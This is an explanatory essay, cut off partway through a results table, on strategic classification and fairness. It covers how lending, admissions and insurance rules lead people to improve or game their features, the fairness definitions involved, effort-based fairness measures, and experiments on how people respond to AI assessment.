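# Fairness and effort: whether decision rules that reward effort lead both sexes and all races to invest more

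## The question and the terms it needs

Banks, employers, universities and courts use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a job, a place or bail. Some people who know roughly how such a model sorts them change what they do to get a better decision. Researchers who study fairness and effort ask whether groups that start from different positions will all invest more over time if a decision rule rewards effort and treats people who made the same effort alike, whatever their sex or race. The work comes partly from the economics of incentives and partly from computer science, where a rule that sorts cases into classes such as "approve" and "reject" is called a classifier.

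Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, studied 704 US households that had answered a Federal Reserve survey every year from 2019 to 2022. They trained several models to predict which households had missed a credit-card payment in the year before the last survey. They sorted the households into bands of effort, judged partly by the path of their income, and compared average risk scores for men and women within each band. One model, a random forest (an average over many decision trees), treated the sexes about evenly overall but was among the least even in the higher effort bands. The researchers feared that a lender who used it might discourage people from trying harder. They could not settle this with their data, because nobody in the survey was reacting to the model and the comparison required only ten people of each sex in a band. Testing their guess about incentives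 requires an account of how a person decides.

Suppose, then, that a woman in one of these households is thinking of taking extra shifts before she applies for a loan. Getting the loan is worth $2,000 to her. The shifts, once she has counted the wages, still cost her the equivalent of $300 in childcare and lost time. If they lift her chance of approval from 40% to 60%, they bring her 0.2 × $2,000 = $400, and she takes them. If the lender's model gives recent income so little weight that her chance rises only to 50%, they bring her $200, and she stays at home. In general:

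payoff = (value of a good decision × chance of getting it) − cost of effort

Effort here means any action that takes time, money or energy and can change the features the rule uses, the person's true qualification, or both. A person's best response to a rule is the effort that gives them the highest payoff. The marginal reward for effort is the extra chance of a favorable decision that comes from a little more effort, multiplied by what that decision is worth. A man without children might face the same rule and the same reward as the woman in the example and still choose differently, because the shifts are less of a burden to him.

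### The basic model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the standard model of this situation, a game between two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant, who knows the classifier, may then change his features before Jury classifies him, at a cost known to both. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance and does so only if the move costs less than 2. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other replies. Jury tries to find the rule that classifies most accurately after Contestant has replied.

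Their example is school admission. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with success at school, so a school might want to use it, but parents could then buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that pupils from homes with more than 50 books do well, that each extra book costs 0.1, and that admission is worth 2 to a family. If the school announces the true cut-off, every home with 32 to 50 books buys enough to reach 51, and the school admits pupils it did not want. If it announces 70 instead, a home with 51 books will pay 1.9 for the 19 it needs, but a home with 50 would have to pay 2 for 20 books and gains nothing by doing so. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted. For costs of this kind, where the cost of a move depends only on the values of the two positions, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently learn a rule arbitrarily close to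 the best possible one. For costs in general, they showed that even coming close is NP-hard, which in practice makes it infeasible for large problems.

The school succeeds at the families' expense, since every home with between 51 and 69 books has bought some for show. The model also scores Jury against Contestant's original features, so any change Contestant makes in response counts only as noise, and no one in the model can become a better student.

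### Improvement and gaming

We have to drop that restriction before we can ask whether a rule makes people invest more in the ordinary sense. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student who can either study for a test or cheat on it. Both raise the mark, but only studying adds to what the student knows. Effort that raises a person's true qualification is called improvement, and effort that raises only the features is called gaming. Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, give an example from lending, where a bank's algorithm favours applicants with several credit cards, so people take out more cards without becoming more creditworthy.

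Kleinberg and Raghavan give each person a fixed budget of effort instead of the cost in the payoff above. They note that the two are in a sense equivalent, since for every cost some budget produces the same behaviour. The cost version is more useful for this question because someone with a fixed budget always uses all of it, so a rule can move effort from cheating to studying but cannot raise the total.

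Telling improvement from gaming is harder than these examples suggest. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that screens applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, they have improved. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra work changes the company's prediction but not the applicants' skill. Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average true qualification after people respond to the rule, minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise, they call the result gaming. They prove that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving a causal discovery problem, which means finding out which features produce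 the outcome and which only accompany it.

The woman's extra shifts count as improvement if a higher income makes a loan easier to repay. If income only marks out the sort of people who repay anyway, the shifts are gaming, however hard she worked. Miller and colleagues concede that the two words carry a moral judgement, usually made from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. One also can't tell from the list of features a rule uses whether people will respond by improving or by gaming. Miller and colleagues construct a case where the rule uses only a by-product of skill, but people still improve because raising the skill and the by-product together is easier than faking the by-product alone.

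Later models let people choose either kind of effort. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025), a person can manipulate, improve or do nothing, and chooses by weighing the gain in the chance of acceptance against the effort required. Manipulation takes less effort, while improvement tends to raise the score more, and both the effort required and the effect on the score may differ between groups.

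### What counts as fair

Most definitions of fairness in this literature compare rates between groups. In an example with 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, 60 from group A and 30 from group B would repay.

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, such as 45 of the 100 in A and 45 of the 100 in B. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of those who would repay, such as 48 of the 60 in A and 24 of the 30 in B (80% of each). Equalised odds requires this and also that the lender approve the same share of those who would not repay, such as 4 of the 40 in A and 7 of the 70 in B (10% of each).

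Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the last two because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. For example, demographic parity would let a lender approve 45 good borrowers from A and 45 bad ones from B, but would not let a lender with perfect foresight approve exactly the 60 from A and the 30 from B who would repay.

Individual fairness, as defined in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), requires that people who are similar for the purpose at hand face similar chances. If two applicants stand 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's must lie between 60% and 80%. The result depends on the scale, which Dwork and colleagues want to be public and open to dispute. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.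 Two people with the same CV are identical on most such scales even if one had to work far harder for it, so Nguyen and colleagues built effort into the measure. Parity given effort applies the idea to groups by requiring that, among people who made the same effort, each group receives good decisions at the same rate.

Decision rules also differ in whether they use sex and race. A group-blind rule ignores them, as when a lender approves everyone who scores 620 or more. A group-specific rule uses different thresholds, weights or consequences for different groups, for instance a threshold of 620 for group A and 600 for group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro calculated what the choice costs a lender, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and a lender who profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender makes the maximum profit when free to set any threshold for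 each race. A single race-blind threshold brings in 99.3% of that, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under the race-blind threshold, however, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian ones. The calculation assumes that borrowers don't change their scores in response to the threshold.

Once people respond to a decision rule, its error rates also act as incentives. In the model of *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), each person chooses whether to make the effort and receives a reward or a penalty according to the decision. Someone who makes the effort gets the good decision at the true positive rate, and someone who does not gets it at the false positive rate, so effort raises the chance of a good decision by the difference between the two rates. In the example of equalised odds, that difference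 is 80% − 10% = 70 percentage points for both A and B. Equalised odds thus give both groups the same extra chance, but do not guarantee equal effort, because the effort may be harder for one group or the loan may be worth more to it.

The decision-maker can therefore also influence behaviour by changing the stakes, meaning the size of the reward or penalty, and this can ease the well-known conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires approved borrowers to repay at the same rate in each group. Under equalised odds in the example above, the lender approves 52 people in A, of whom 48 repay (92%), and 31 in B, of whom 24 repay (77%), so predictive parity fails. It will fail as long as the groups differ in the share who would repay and the lender makes mistakes. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that both conditions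 can hold if the stakes differ by group. The decision-maker first equalises the error rates, then adjusts what each group stands to gain or lose until equal shares of both choose to comply. If B had 60 good borrowers instead of 30, its figures would match A's.

In the United States, the law on whether a lender may do any of this is changing. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, issued a rule that restricts special credit programmes aimed at customers by race, sex or religion, according to *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The Bureau also stopped using statistical evidence of unintended bias to enforce the main credit discrimination statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule pushes lenders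 towards group-blind rules and weakens one way of challenging the unequal results. Two organisations sued in October to stop it, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the bodies representing them.

### Three questions in one

"Does everyone invest more?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether effort rises at all, whether it rises in every group, and whether the gap between the groups closes. Here are invented figures for two groups of equal size, in hours of training a month.

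| | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Rule X | 14 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Rule Y | 16 | 5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Rule Z | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Rule X raises effort in both groups and widens the gap between them. Rule Y raises average effort, but group B trains less. Rule Z closes the gap because group A makes less effort. Someone who reports only the average could recommend X or Y, and someone who reports only the gap could recommend Z.

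In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, a firm that imposes demographic parity or equal opportunity without anticipating how people will react can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve, even as it equalises the rates. Efthymiou and colleagues address this problem by measuring the gap in effort directly. An outside body names the features worth improving, and the decision-maker must keep the difference between groups in effort on those features below a set tolerance. This limits the gap but does not by itself determine whether both groups make much effort or little.

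More effort does not always mean more welfare. The families with attics full of unread books worked harder for the same school places. Even when effort brings real improvement, a decision-maker can raise effort by making failure worse. Suppose again that effort raises the chance of a good decision from 10% to 80%, that a good decision is worth 10 and a bad one 0, and that the effort costs 8. Effort adds 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the expected payoff, which is less than it costs, so the person makes no effort and expects 0.1 × 10 = 1. If a bad decision now carries a penalty of 5, effort adds 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, so the person makes it, but the expected payoff falls to 8 − 1 − 8 = −1. The lender now has a better borrower and may be better off, so whether the rule is good depends on whose gains count and how much.

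## How a decision rule changes what people work at

When a rule rewards effort, people still choose what to work at, and they tend to choose whatever raises their score fastest. Kleinberg and Raghavan model this choice. An evaluator wants people to work at one thing rather than another, but she can't see how they spend their time. She sees only features such as marks, so she has to steer people through the weight she gives each feature.

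### From hours to marks

In their main example a teacher grades a class on a test and on homework. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. He has a fixed budget of effort, say ten hours, to divide among the three. The model also needs a table, or matrix, of how many points an hour of each activity adds to each mark:

| One hour of | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
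| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 |

With these numbers studying is the slower way to raise either mark taken alone. In general, if x_j is the effort that goes into activity j, and α_ji is the entry in the table for activity j and feature i, then

F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + …)

where F_i is the resulting feature and f_i is a curve that always rises but may flatten out, so that the tenth hour can add less than the first. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it is a straight line. Ten hours of study then add 20 points to each mark.

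The teacher combines the marks into a grade, β_T × test + β_W × homework, and the student divides his hours to get the highest grade he can. If the two weights add up to 1, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade however the weight is split, while an hour of cheating adds 3β_T and an hour of copying adds 3β_W. If the test counts for 80%, cheating adds 2.4 points an hour, so the student cheats for all ten hours. If the test counts for 50%, cheating and copying each add only 1.5 points an hour, so he studies for all ten. He studies as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

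An activity that raises two measures can be the best use of effort because each hour counts toward both. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the same effect in restaurant rankings. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both numbers, so a platform that balances the two gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food.

### When no weighting works

Now suppose the answers become easier to find, so that cheating adds 5 points an hour to one mark and copying adds 5 points an hour to the other. An hour of study still adds 2 points to each mark. The student could get the same marks from 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise either mark further. He gains from this swap under any rule where higher marks mean a better grade, so no rule that uses only these two marks can get him to study.

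Kleinberg and Raghavan turned this swap into a general test. They define an activity's substitutability as the smallest total effort, on any mix of activities, that does at least as well on every feature as one unit of effort on that activity. It is never more than 1, because an activity can always replace itself. If the substitutability of the activity the evaluator wants is 1, some set of weights makes it optimal to put the whole budget into that activity, but if it is below 1, no rule does. In the example with 3 points an hour, replacing an hour of study by cheating and copying takes 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 hours, so the substitutability is 1. With 5 points an hour the swap takes 0.8 hours, so the substitutability is below 1. When the evaluator wants a mixture of activities, she has to check whether some combination of them can be replaced with less total effort. The answer doesn't depend on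 the size of the budget or the shape of the curves, although the right weights do.

If no weighted sum of marks can make studying the student's best choice, no rule with bonuses or cut-offs can either, as long as better features never make the outcome worse. To use a weighted sum, the teacher needs weights under which no activity beats studying. Finding those weights is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and finding the swap that takes the least effort is its mirror image, or dual. The two problems have the same optimal value, so either an effort-saving swap exists and defeats every rule of this kind, or suitable weights exist. The curves have to flatten rather than steepen because only then does a student who gains nothing by moving one hour also gain nothing by moving five.

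The result is encouraging for anyone who wants simple, public rules, but it assumes that the evaluator knows the table, and it concerns one student at a time. With two groups, one set of weights has to serve both. Suppose pupils in group A face the original table, while those in group B have nowhere quiet to do homework, so an hour of study adds 2 points to their test mark but only 1.5 to their homework mark. Group A studies if the test counts for 33% to 67% of the grade, but group B studies only if it counts for 43% to 60%. If a teacher applies the same 65% test weight to everyone, group A studies and group B cheats.

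Some rules discourage behavior that the evaluator does not want to discourage. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks on a child welfare risk-scoring tool that counted a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argued that families might avoid those services for fear of looking risky.

### Rewarding a feature without its cause

The teacher knows that studying is the good activity, but a lender or employer often knows only that some feature went along with good outcomes in past records. Miller and colleagues proved that such records are not enough to find a rule that encourages improvement. They imagined a method that always found such a rule if one existed and otherwise reported failure. Using it to look for a rule that raises programming skill when applicants can change only their open-source contributions would show which of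 the two causes the other. Repeating this for every linked pair of variables would reveal the whole map of causes, which cannot in general be worked out from past records alone, so the method must use other information. Miller and colleagues also mention evidence suggesting that rewarding punctuality does not make staff more productive, though one might expect it to.

Knowing the causes still doesn't settle which features to reward. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives a toy example of a car insurer. Customers are safer if they know how to ride a motorcycle, which helps them predict what motorcyclists will do, and if they drive defensively, which the insurer can't observe. The insurer can observe whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or hold a motorcycle licence, and it can offer a discount for any of these.

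| Discount for | What customers do | Direct effect on safety | Effect through driving style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Buy a new car and drive it carefully | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | Buy a minivan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Learn to ride and become more reckless | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The effect of rewarding a feature depends on what people do to acquire it and on everything else that changes when they do. Minivan drivers have fewer accidents in the insurer's records because many of them are careful parents, but a reckless driver who buys a minivan for the discount stays reckless. Having a motorcycle licence does improve safety, yet rewarding it makes the roads more dangerous. Rewarding car ownership makes the roads safer, even though owning a car has no direct effect on safety.

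Shavit and colleagues propose that the insurer learn by experiment how rewarding each feature changes the outcome. It first publishes a rule that rewards nothing and records the average outcome. It then rewards one feature at a time and records how much the average changes. Those changes, all scaled by the same factor, become the weights of the final rule. With three features this takes four rounds, or one round if the insurer tries the four rules on different customers at the same time. Shavit and colleagues prove that, with enough customers in each round, the final rule comes as close as one likes to the best linear rule of the same overall size. This method gets around the obstacle that Miller and colleagues found, because publishing a rule is itself an experiment.

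This method experiments on people, though, and the insurer prices badly during the experiment. Shavit and colleagues recommend it mainly where outcomes appear quickly, as with short-term credit, and their proofs assume new customers in every round. Their model also assumes that everyone who responds to a rule makes the same change and finds it equally hard. If women or Black customers found a change harder to make, the average outcome could rise while theirs hardly moved.

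### One bar for two groups

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies decision rules that one group finds harder to game than another. For instance, a college sets the same bar for everyone, but raising a score is at least as hard for group B as for group A. The obstacle may be money, time or access, as with coaching for the SAT, the American admissions test. As in the admissions model of Hardt and colleagues, the college wants to sort people by their original scores, so all effort to raise them is gaming.

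In an invented example, scores run from 0 to 1, people are spread evenly along the scale, and those who start at 0.5 or above are qualified. Admission is worth 1 unit of effort. Raising a score by 0.1 takes 0.25 units for a member of group A and 0.5 for a member of group B, so people in A will raise their scores by at most 0.4 and people in B by at most 0.2. A college that dealt only with A would set its bar at 0.9 and make no mistakes. One that dealt only with B would set it at 0.7. With a single bar at 0.8, everyone in A who starts at 0.4 or above gets in, as does everyone in B who starts at 0.6 or above. The college therefore admits unqualified people from A (those between 0.4 and 0.5) and rejects qualified people from B (those between 0.5 and 0.6). Hu and colleagues prove that any bar worth choosing makes only these two kinds of mistake, unless it happens to sort one of the groups perfectly.

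The groups also differ in effort. Group A raises its scores by an average of 0.08 across all its members, and group B by 0.02. B's increase is a quarter of A's because its cost of raising a score is twice as high, so half as many people try, and those who do raise their scores by half as much on average. This gap arises even though the college does not consider anyone's group.

Paying part of group B's costs, an obvious remedy, can help only the institution. Hu and colleagues found such cases in a model where the institution chooses a subsidy along with its bar, weighing its mistakes against the money it spends. In their worked example, scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Members of A are qualified at scores of 0.4 and above, and members of B at 0.3 and above (the model allows for a test that understates B's ability). Moving from a score x to a score y costs a member of A (8√y + y)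 − (8√x + x), and a member of B 12√y − 12√x.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B's costs that the institution pays | 0 | 44% |
| Bar | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Mistakes about group A | Admits unqualified people from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Mistakes about group B | None | Rejects qualified people from 0.3 to 0.348 |

Because the subsidy makes it easier for qualified people in B to reach a high bar, the institution can raise the bar to keep out the unqualified people in A. A woman in B who starts at 0.35 pays 0.47 to reach the bar without the subsidy. With it she pays 0.99, even after the institution covers its share, because the bar is so much higher. A man in B who starts at 0.32 would get in without the subsidy but gives up with it. People in A face the higher bar without a subsidy, and no candidate in either group gains.

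The figures in the example imply that members of B now raise their scores about four times as far on average as before, and members of A about a third further. All of this is gaming, so nobody is better qualified at the end, although someone who measured only effort would call the result a success.

The theorem proves only that such cases exist. Hu and colleagues give further examples, some with linear costs, and note that subsidies do not always do harm. An institution can prevent the harm by paying the subsidy without changing its bar. We therefore can't judge a subsidy for exam coaching or application fees without knowing how the institution will set its bar afterwards.

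### The price that qualified people pay

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring the social burden of a bar, which is the least a qualified person would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The social gap is the difference in burden between two groups. In the invented college example, a bar of 0.8 puts a burden of 0.225 on group A and 0.45 on group B, a gap of 0.225. If the college raises the bar to 0.9, the burdens become 0.4 and 0.8, and the gap grows to 0.4.

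For a broad class of costs, Milli and colleagues prove that any bar more accurate than the one an institution would set if nobody gamed also puts a higher burden on qualified people. They show that the social gap grows as the bar rises, whether a group is at a disadvantage because its qualified members tend to have lower scores or because each change costs it more. If the disadvantaged group's costs are always κ times the other group's and the qualified members of both start from the same scores, the gap equals (κ − 1) times the other group's burden. This is why the gap in the college example equals A's burden.

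Milli and colleagues illustrated this with the real credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Milli and colleagues first assumed that each extra point takes everyone the same effort. They found that raising the bar for a loan always widened the gap between the effort that Black and white borrowers who repay would need to reach it. The gap widened faster when they assumed that points take Black applicants more effort, as they might if people cut their debts by earning more and Black workers earn less. Because the effort was assumed, the exercise can show the direction of the effect but not its size.

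Social burden also differs from effort. It includes what acceptance would require of people who never try because it would take too much, so a rule can raise a group's burden while lowering the group's effort.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a high burden looks less bad if what people do to pass the bar makes them better at the job or safer as borrowers. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that a firm sets a stricter bar when it expects people to manipulate or improve. They also found that the stricter bar leads more people to improve, because a small, easy trick will get someone over a bar that is close but not one that is further off.

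Suppose, again with invented numbers, that acceptance is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.1 and adds 5 or 10 points with equal probability. Improvement costs 0.4 and adds 15 or 25.

| Starting score | Best choice with the bar at 60 | Best choice with the bar at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Manipulate | Improve |
| 45 | Improve | Improve |
| 35 | Improve | Do nothing |

Raising the bar moves the applicant at 55 from gaming to improvement, because gaming was certain to work before and now works only half the time. The applicant at 35 stops trying, because the bar is now above their dropout threshold. If one group has more people near 55 and the other has more near 35, the same change raises improvement in the first group and lowers it in the second. So the stricter bar that Alhanouti and Naghizadeh recommend to firms may raise average improvement but hurt the group that starts further back.

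### Whether people respond as the models assume

All these results assume that people know the rule, work out their best response to it and carry it out. Milli and colleagues doubted that anyone does this exactly. They expected people to learn a new rule gradually, as self-published romance writers did when they swapped tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Experiments have since tested parts of this assumption.

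The largest body of evidence comes from *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), which reports twelve preregistered studies with 13,342 participants on whether people present themselves differently when they believe that an AI, rather than a person, will assess them. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half read that an AI would judge how they approached an unspecified task, and half that a person would. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people facing the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed more strongly that the assessor would favour analytical traits (5.79 against 4.19), and a statistical analysis suggested that this belief accounted for part of the shift.

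The effect held up in other settings. Among 1,166 people in a representative American sample who imagined applying for a job, those facing an AI again described themselves as more analytical, by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and the difference was larger among younger people. In another experiment with 1,138 people, the difference was 0.26. Goergen and colleagues also advertised a real event-planning job on Upwork, a website for freelancers, in two versions that differed only in who would assess the applications. The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average on the analytical scale if they expected an AI and 4.02 if they expected a person. This result is weaker evidence, because the researchers could not ensure that freelancers were assigned to the two versions at random.

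These studies give good support to one part of the theory, that people move towards what they think the assessor rewards. People do so even when they have to guess, as participants did when Goergen and colleagues told them nothing about what the AI valued. The reward in the payoff formula is therefore the one people believe in, and a rule may shift behaviour in a direction that it does not reward at all. The studies are less informative about the formula's cost term, because calling oneself analytical on a form takes no time or money. They can't show how many people would take a course or pay down a debt, or whether women and men would do so equally.

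Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, studied what happens when people know the rule. Participants in their user study learned how much each feature counted and how much effort it took to change. The effort required rose in three steps, so it made sense to work on several features rather than just one. Participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important. The errors grew when there were more features or when the weights were more uneven. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into whichever feature started lower, as if to even them up.

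Such mistakes can make people waste effort. Suppose a lender scores applicants by 0.7 × payment record + 0.3 × income, each out of 100, and approves anyone who reaches 55.8. Suppose also that changing a feature takes effort equal to the square of the change, and that approval is worth more than any of the effort described below. An applicant with 50 on both features can get approved with the least effort by adding 7 points to her payment record and 3 to her income, which takes 49 + 9 = 58 units. If she thinks the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, she adds about 6.3 and 5.2 instead. She still gets the loan, but uses about 67 units of effort.

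An applicant with 40 for payment record and 60 for income makes the same mistake with a worse result. His true score is 46, but he thinks it is 49, so he underestimates how far he is from the bar. He adds about 7.4 to his payment record and 6.1 to his income, at a total effort of about 92. This brings his true score to 53, and the lender turns him down. Ebrahimi and colleagues work out the full range of such errors. Some people stop short of the bar, some overshoot it, and others do nothing because they wrongly think they already qualify or have no chance.

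Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can be worse off when applicants are bad at gaming its rule. If many qualified applicants stop short while unqualified ones overshoot, the firm ends up with a worse selection than if all applicants had calculated perfectly. These errors may also differ between groups. In the model of Efthymiou and colleagues, people infer the rule from the results of others in their own group, so two groups facing the same published rule may end up working at different things.

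## Measuring the effort people have already made

A lender that wants to treat people of equal effort alike must first find out how much effort each of them has made. Its records show income and payments, but not the extra shifts or evening classes behind them. Robinson (2024), in *How to Make Critical Decision-Making Systems Fairer and Build Trust in AI*, a University of Maryland article about the project behind Nguyen and colleagues' work, gives the example of two university applicants with the same SAT score. One had tutors at an expensive private school, and the other came from a public school short of money.

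Many computer scientists instead measure the effort a person would still have to make. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), for example, calculates the smallest change that would get a rejected applicant approved. Nguyen and colleagues object that this quantity changes whenever the lender changes its model and doesn't exist for people already approved. They wanted a measure that depends only on a person's own history.

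### Effort as force

Nguyen and colleagues took their formula from physics, where force equals mass times acceleration. It builds on the philosopher Olivier Massin's argument that effort is a force people exert against resistance, not the spending of a limited stock of energy, as others had proposed. On this view, someone who meets more resistance has to make more effort to get equally far. Nguyen and colleagues call the resistance inertia, by which they mean any disadvantage outside a person's control, such as growing up poor. Acceleration is the rate at which the person's record improves.

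Suppose a household earns $60,000, then $90,000, then $100,000. Its income rose by $30,000 and then by only $10,000, so measuring effort as the acceleration of income would give negative effort to a household that earned more every year. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the acceleration of the running total of income, which goes from $60,000 to $150,000 to $250,000. The speed of that total is each year's income, and its acceleration is the change in income from one year to the next, which is $10,000 in the last year.

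With four years of income, x₁ to x₄, in units of $10,000, the measure is:

average acceleration = ½[(x₃ − x₂) + (x₄ − x₃)] = ½(x₄ − x₂)

effort = inertia × σ(average acceleration), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. Without it, a household whose income fell would have negative effort, and multiplying that by a high inertia would lower the scores of the most disadvantaged households even further. Nguyen and colleagues wanted the more disadvantaged of two households with the same change in income to always score higher.

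The measure of inertia uses race as a stand-in for each person's childhood poverty, which the Federal Reserve survey does not record. In 2012 the child poverty rate in the United States was 13% for White children, 14% for Asian, 25% for Pacific Islander, 36% for American Indian and 39% for Black children. Dividing each group's rate by the highest gives an inertia of 0.33 for a White household and 1 for a Black one.

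If a household's income rises from $40,000 in year two to $60,000 in year four, its average acceleration is ½(6 − 4) = 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73. Its effort is 0.33 × 0.73 = 0.24 if the household is White and 0.73 if it is Black.

### What the scores mean

First-year and third-year income drop out of the formula, so a household that earned $20,000 in year one scores the same as one that earned $80,000 if their later incomes match. Year two of the survey was 2020, when the pandemic put many people out of work. Someone who lost a job that year and later got it back scores as highly as someone who earned a promotion. Nguyen and colleagues also had only income ranges, and used the bottom of each range as the household's income. If one range starts at $50,000 and the next at $75,000, a raise from $74,000 to $76,000 counts as $25,000.

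Inertia has a larger effect on the scores. Since the sigmoid never reaches 1, no White household can score above 0.33, however fast its income grows. A Black household scores 0.5 if its income does not change at all. Working backwards from the formula gives the change in annual income, between year two and year four, that puts a household in each band of effort:

| Effort score | White household | Black household |
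|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Anything from a fall of $17,000 to a rise of $8,000 | Fall of $28,000 to $44,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Rise of $8,000 to $44,000 | Fall of $17,000 to $28,000 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | Rise of more than $44,000 | Fall of $8,000 to $17,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Impossible | Fall of up to $8,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Impossible | No change, or a rise of up to $8,000 |

The White household that gained $20,000 has a score of 0.24. A Black household with the same score has lost about $23,000 a year. On this measure, parity given effort requires a lender to treat the two households alike.

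The Black household may have worked just as hard to keep its loss to $23,000, but the poverty rates behind the three-to-one ratio don't show that raising one's income is three times as hard for Black adults. The rates also describe children in 2012, most of whom were still under 18 when the surveys began. And they are averages. Every Black adult gets an inertia of 1, even though 61% of Black children were not poor, while a White adult who grew up poor gets 0.33. Nguyen and colleagues call race an imperfect proxy and ask for better data on individuals.

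Inertia plays the same role here as the cost of effort in models of strategic classification. It does not take sex into account, so a man and a woman of the same race with the same income path always get the same effort score. A woman who has to pay for childcare before she can take an extra shift gets no credit for that added difficulty. Adding data on childhood poverty would not change this much, because boys and girls grow up in the same homes. The survey also records the income of the household but the sex of the person who answered the questions. If a man answers for a couple and his wife gets a raise, the raise counts as a man's effort.

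### What people in the study judged fair

Nguyen and colleagues tested part of the measure on people before using it. They recruited 149 US residents with a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned each to judge either households, by their income, or criminal defendants, by their past arrests. Each participant saw three sets of charts, and each set showed four years of real records for a reference case and four others. The others had a similar or different trajectory and a similar or different total. Participants rated how much each case differed from the reference in its trajectory, in its total and overall. They also gave each case the score they thought fair for the risk that the household would fail to pay off its card or that the defendant would commit a violent crime if released.

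Differences in trajectory went along with both judgements more closely than differences in total did, as these rank correlations show (1 would be a perfect match):

| | Trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Households: overall difference | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Households: gap between risk scores | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Defendants: overall difference | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Defendants: gap between risk scores | 0.42 | 0.21 |

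The reasons participants wrote down fit the same pattern. Of the usable explanations for households' risk scores, 42% mentioned only the trajectory and 16% only the total.

This is good evidence that people look at the direction a record is moving, but much weaker evidence about effort. Participants were setting risk scores, and a falling income is a warning sign for a lender whoever is to blame. One wrote that the end of the line matters as well as the trajectory, because that is when the bank decides, and another mentioned that someone in a household might have retired or lost a job. Robinson describes an earlier plan to show people pairs of defendants and ask which had made the greater effort, which would have been a more direct test. The published study also did not test inertia, the half of the formula that sharply separates Black and White households, so that half rests on no evidence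 about what people consider fair.

### The audits

To check parity given effort, Nguyen and colleagues sorted households into effort bands 0.1 wide. Within each band, they divided the average risk score of the group the model rated safest by that of the group it rated riskiest, so a ratio of 1 means perfect parity. They also built a measure that compares individual households. It calculates a distance between every two households from the gaps in their effort scores and in their total income over four years, and penalizes a model whenever their risk scores differ by more than that distance allows. They compared a random forest with logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the features, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

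| | Random forest | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 72% | 64% |
| Sex parity, all households | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
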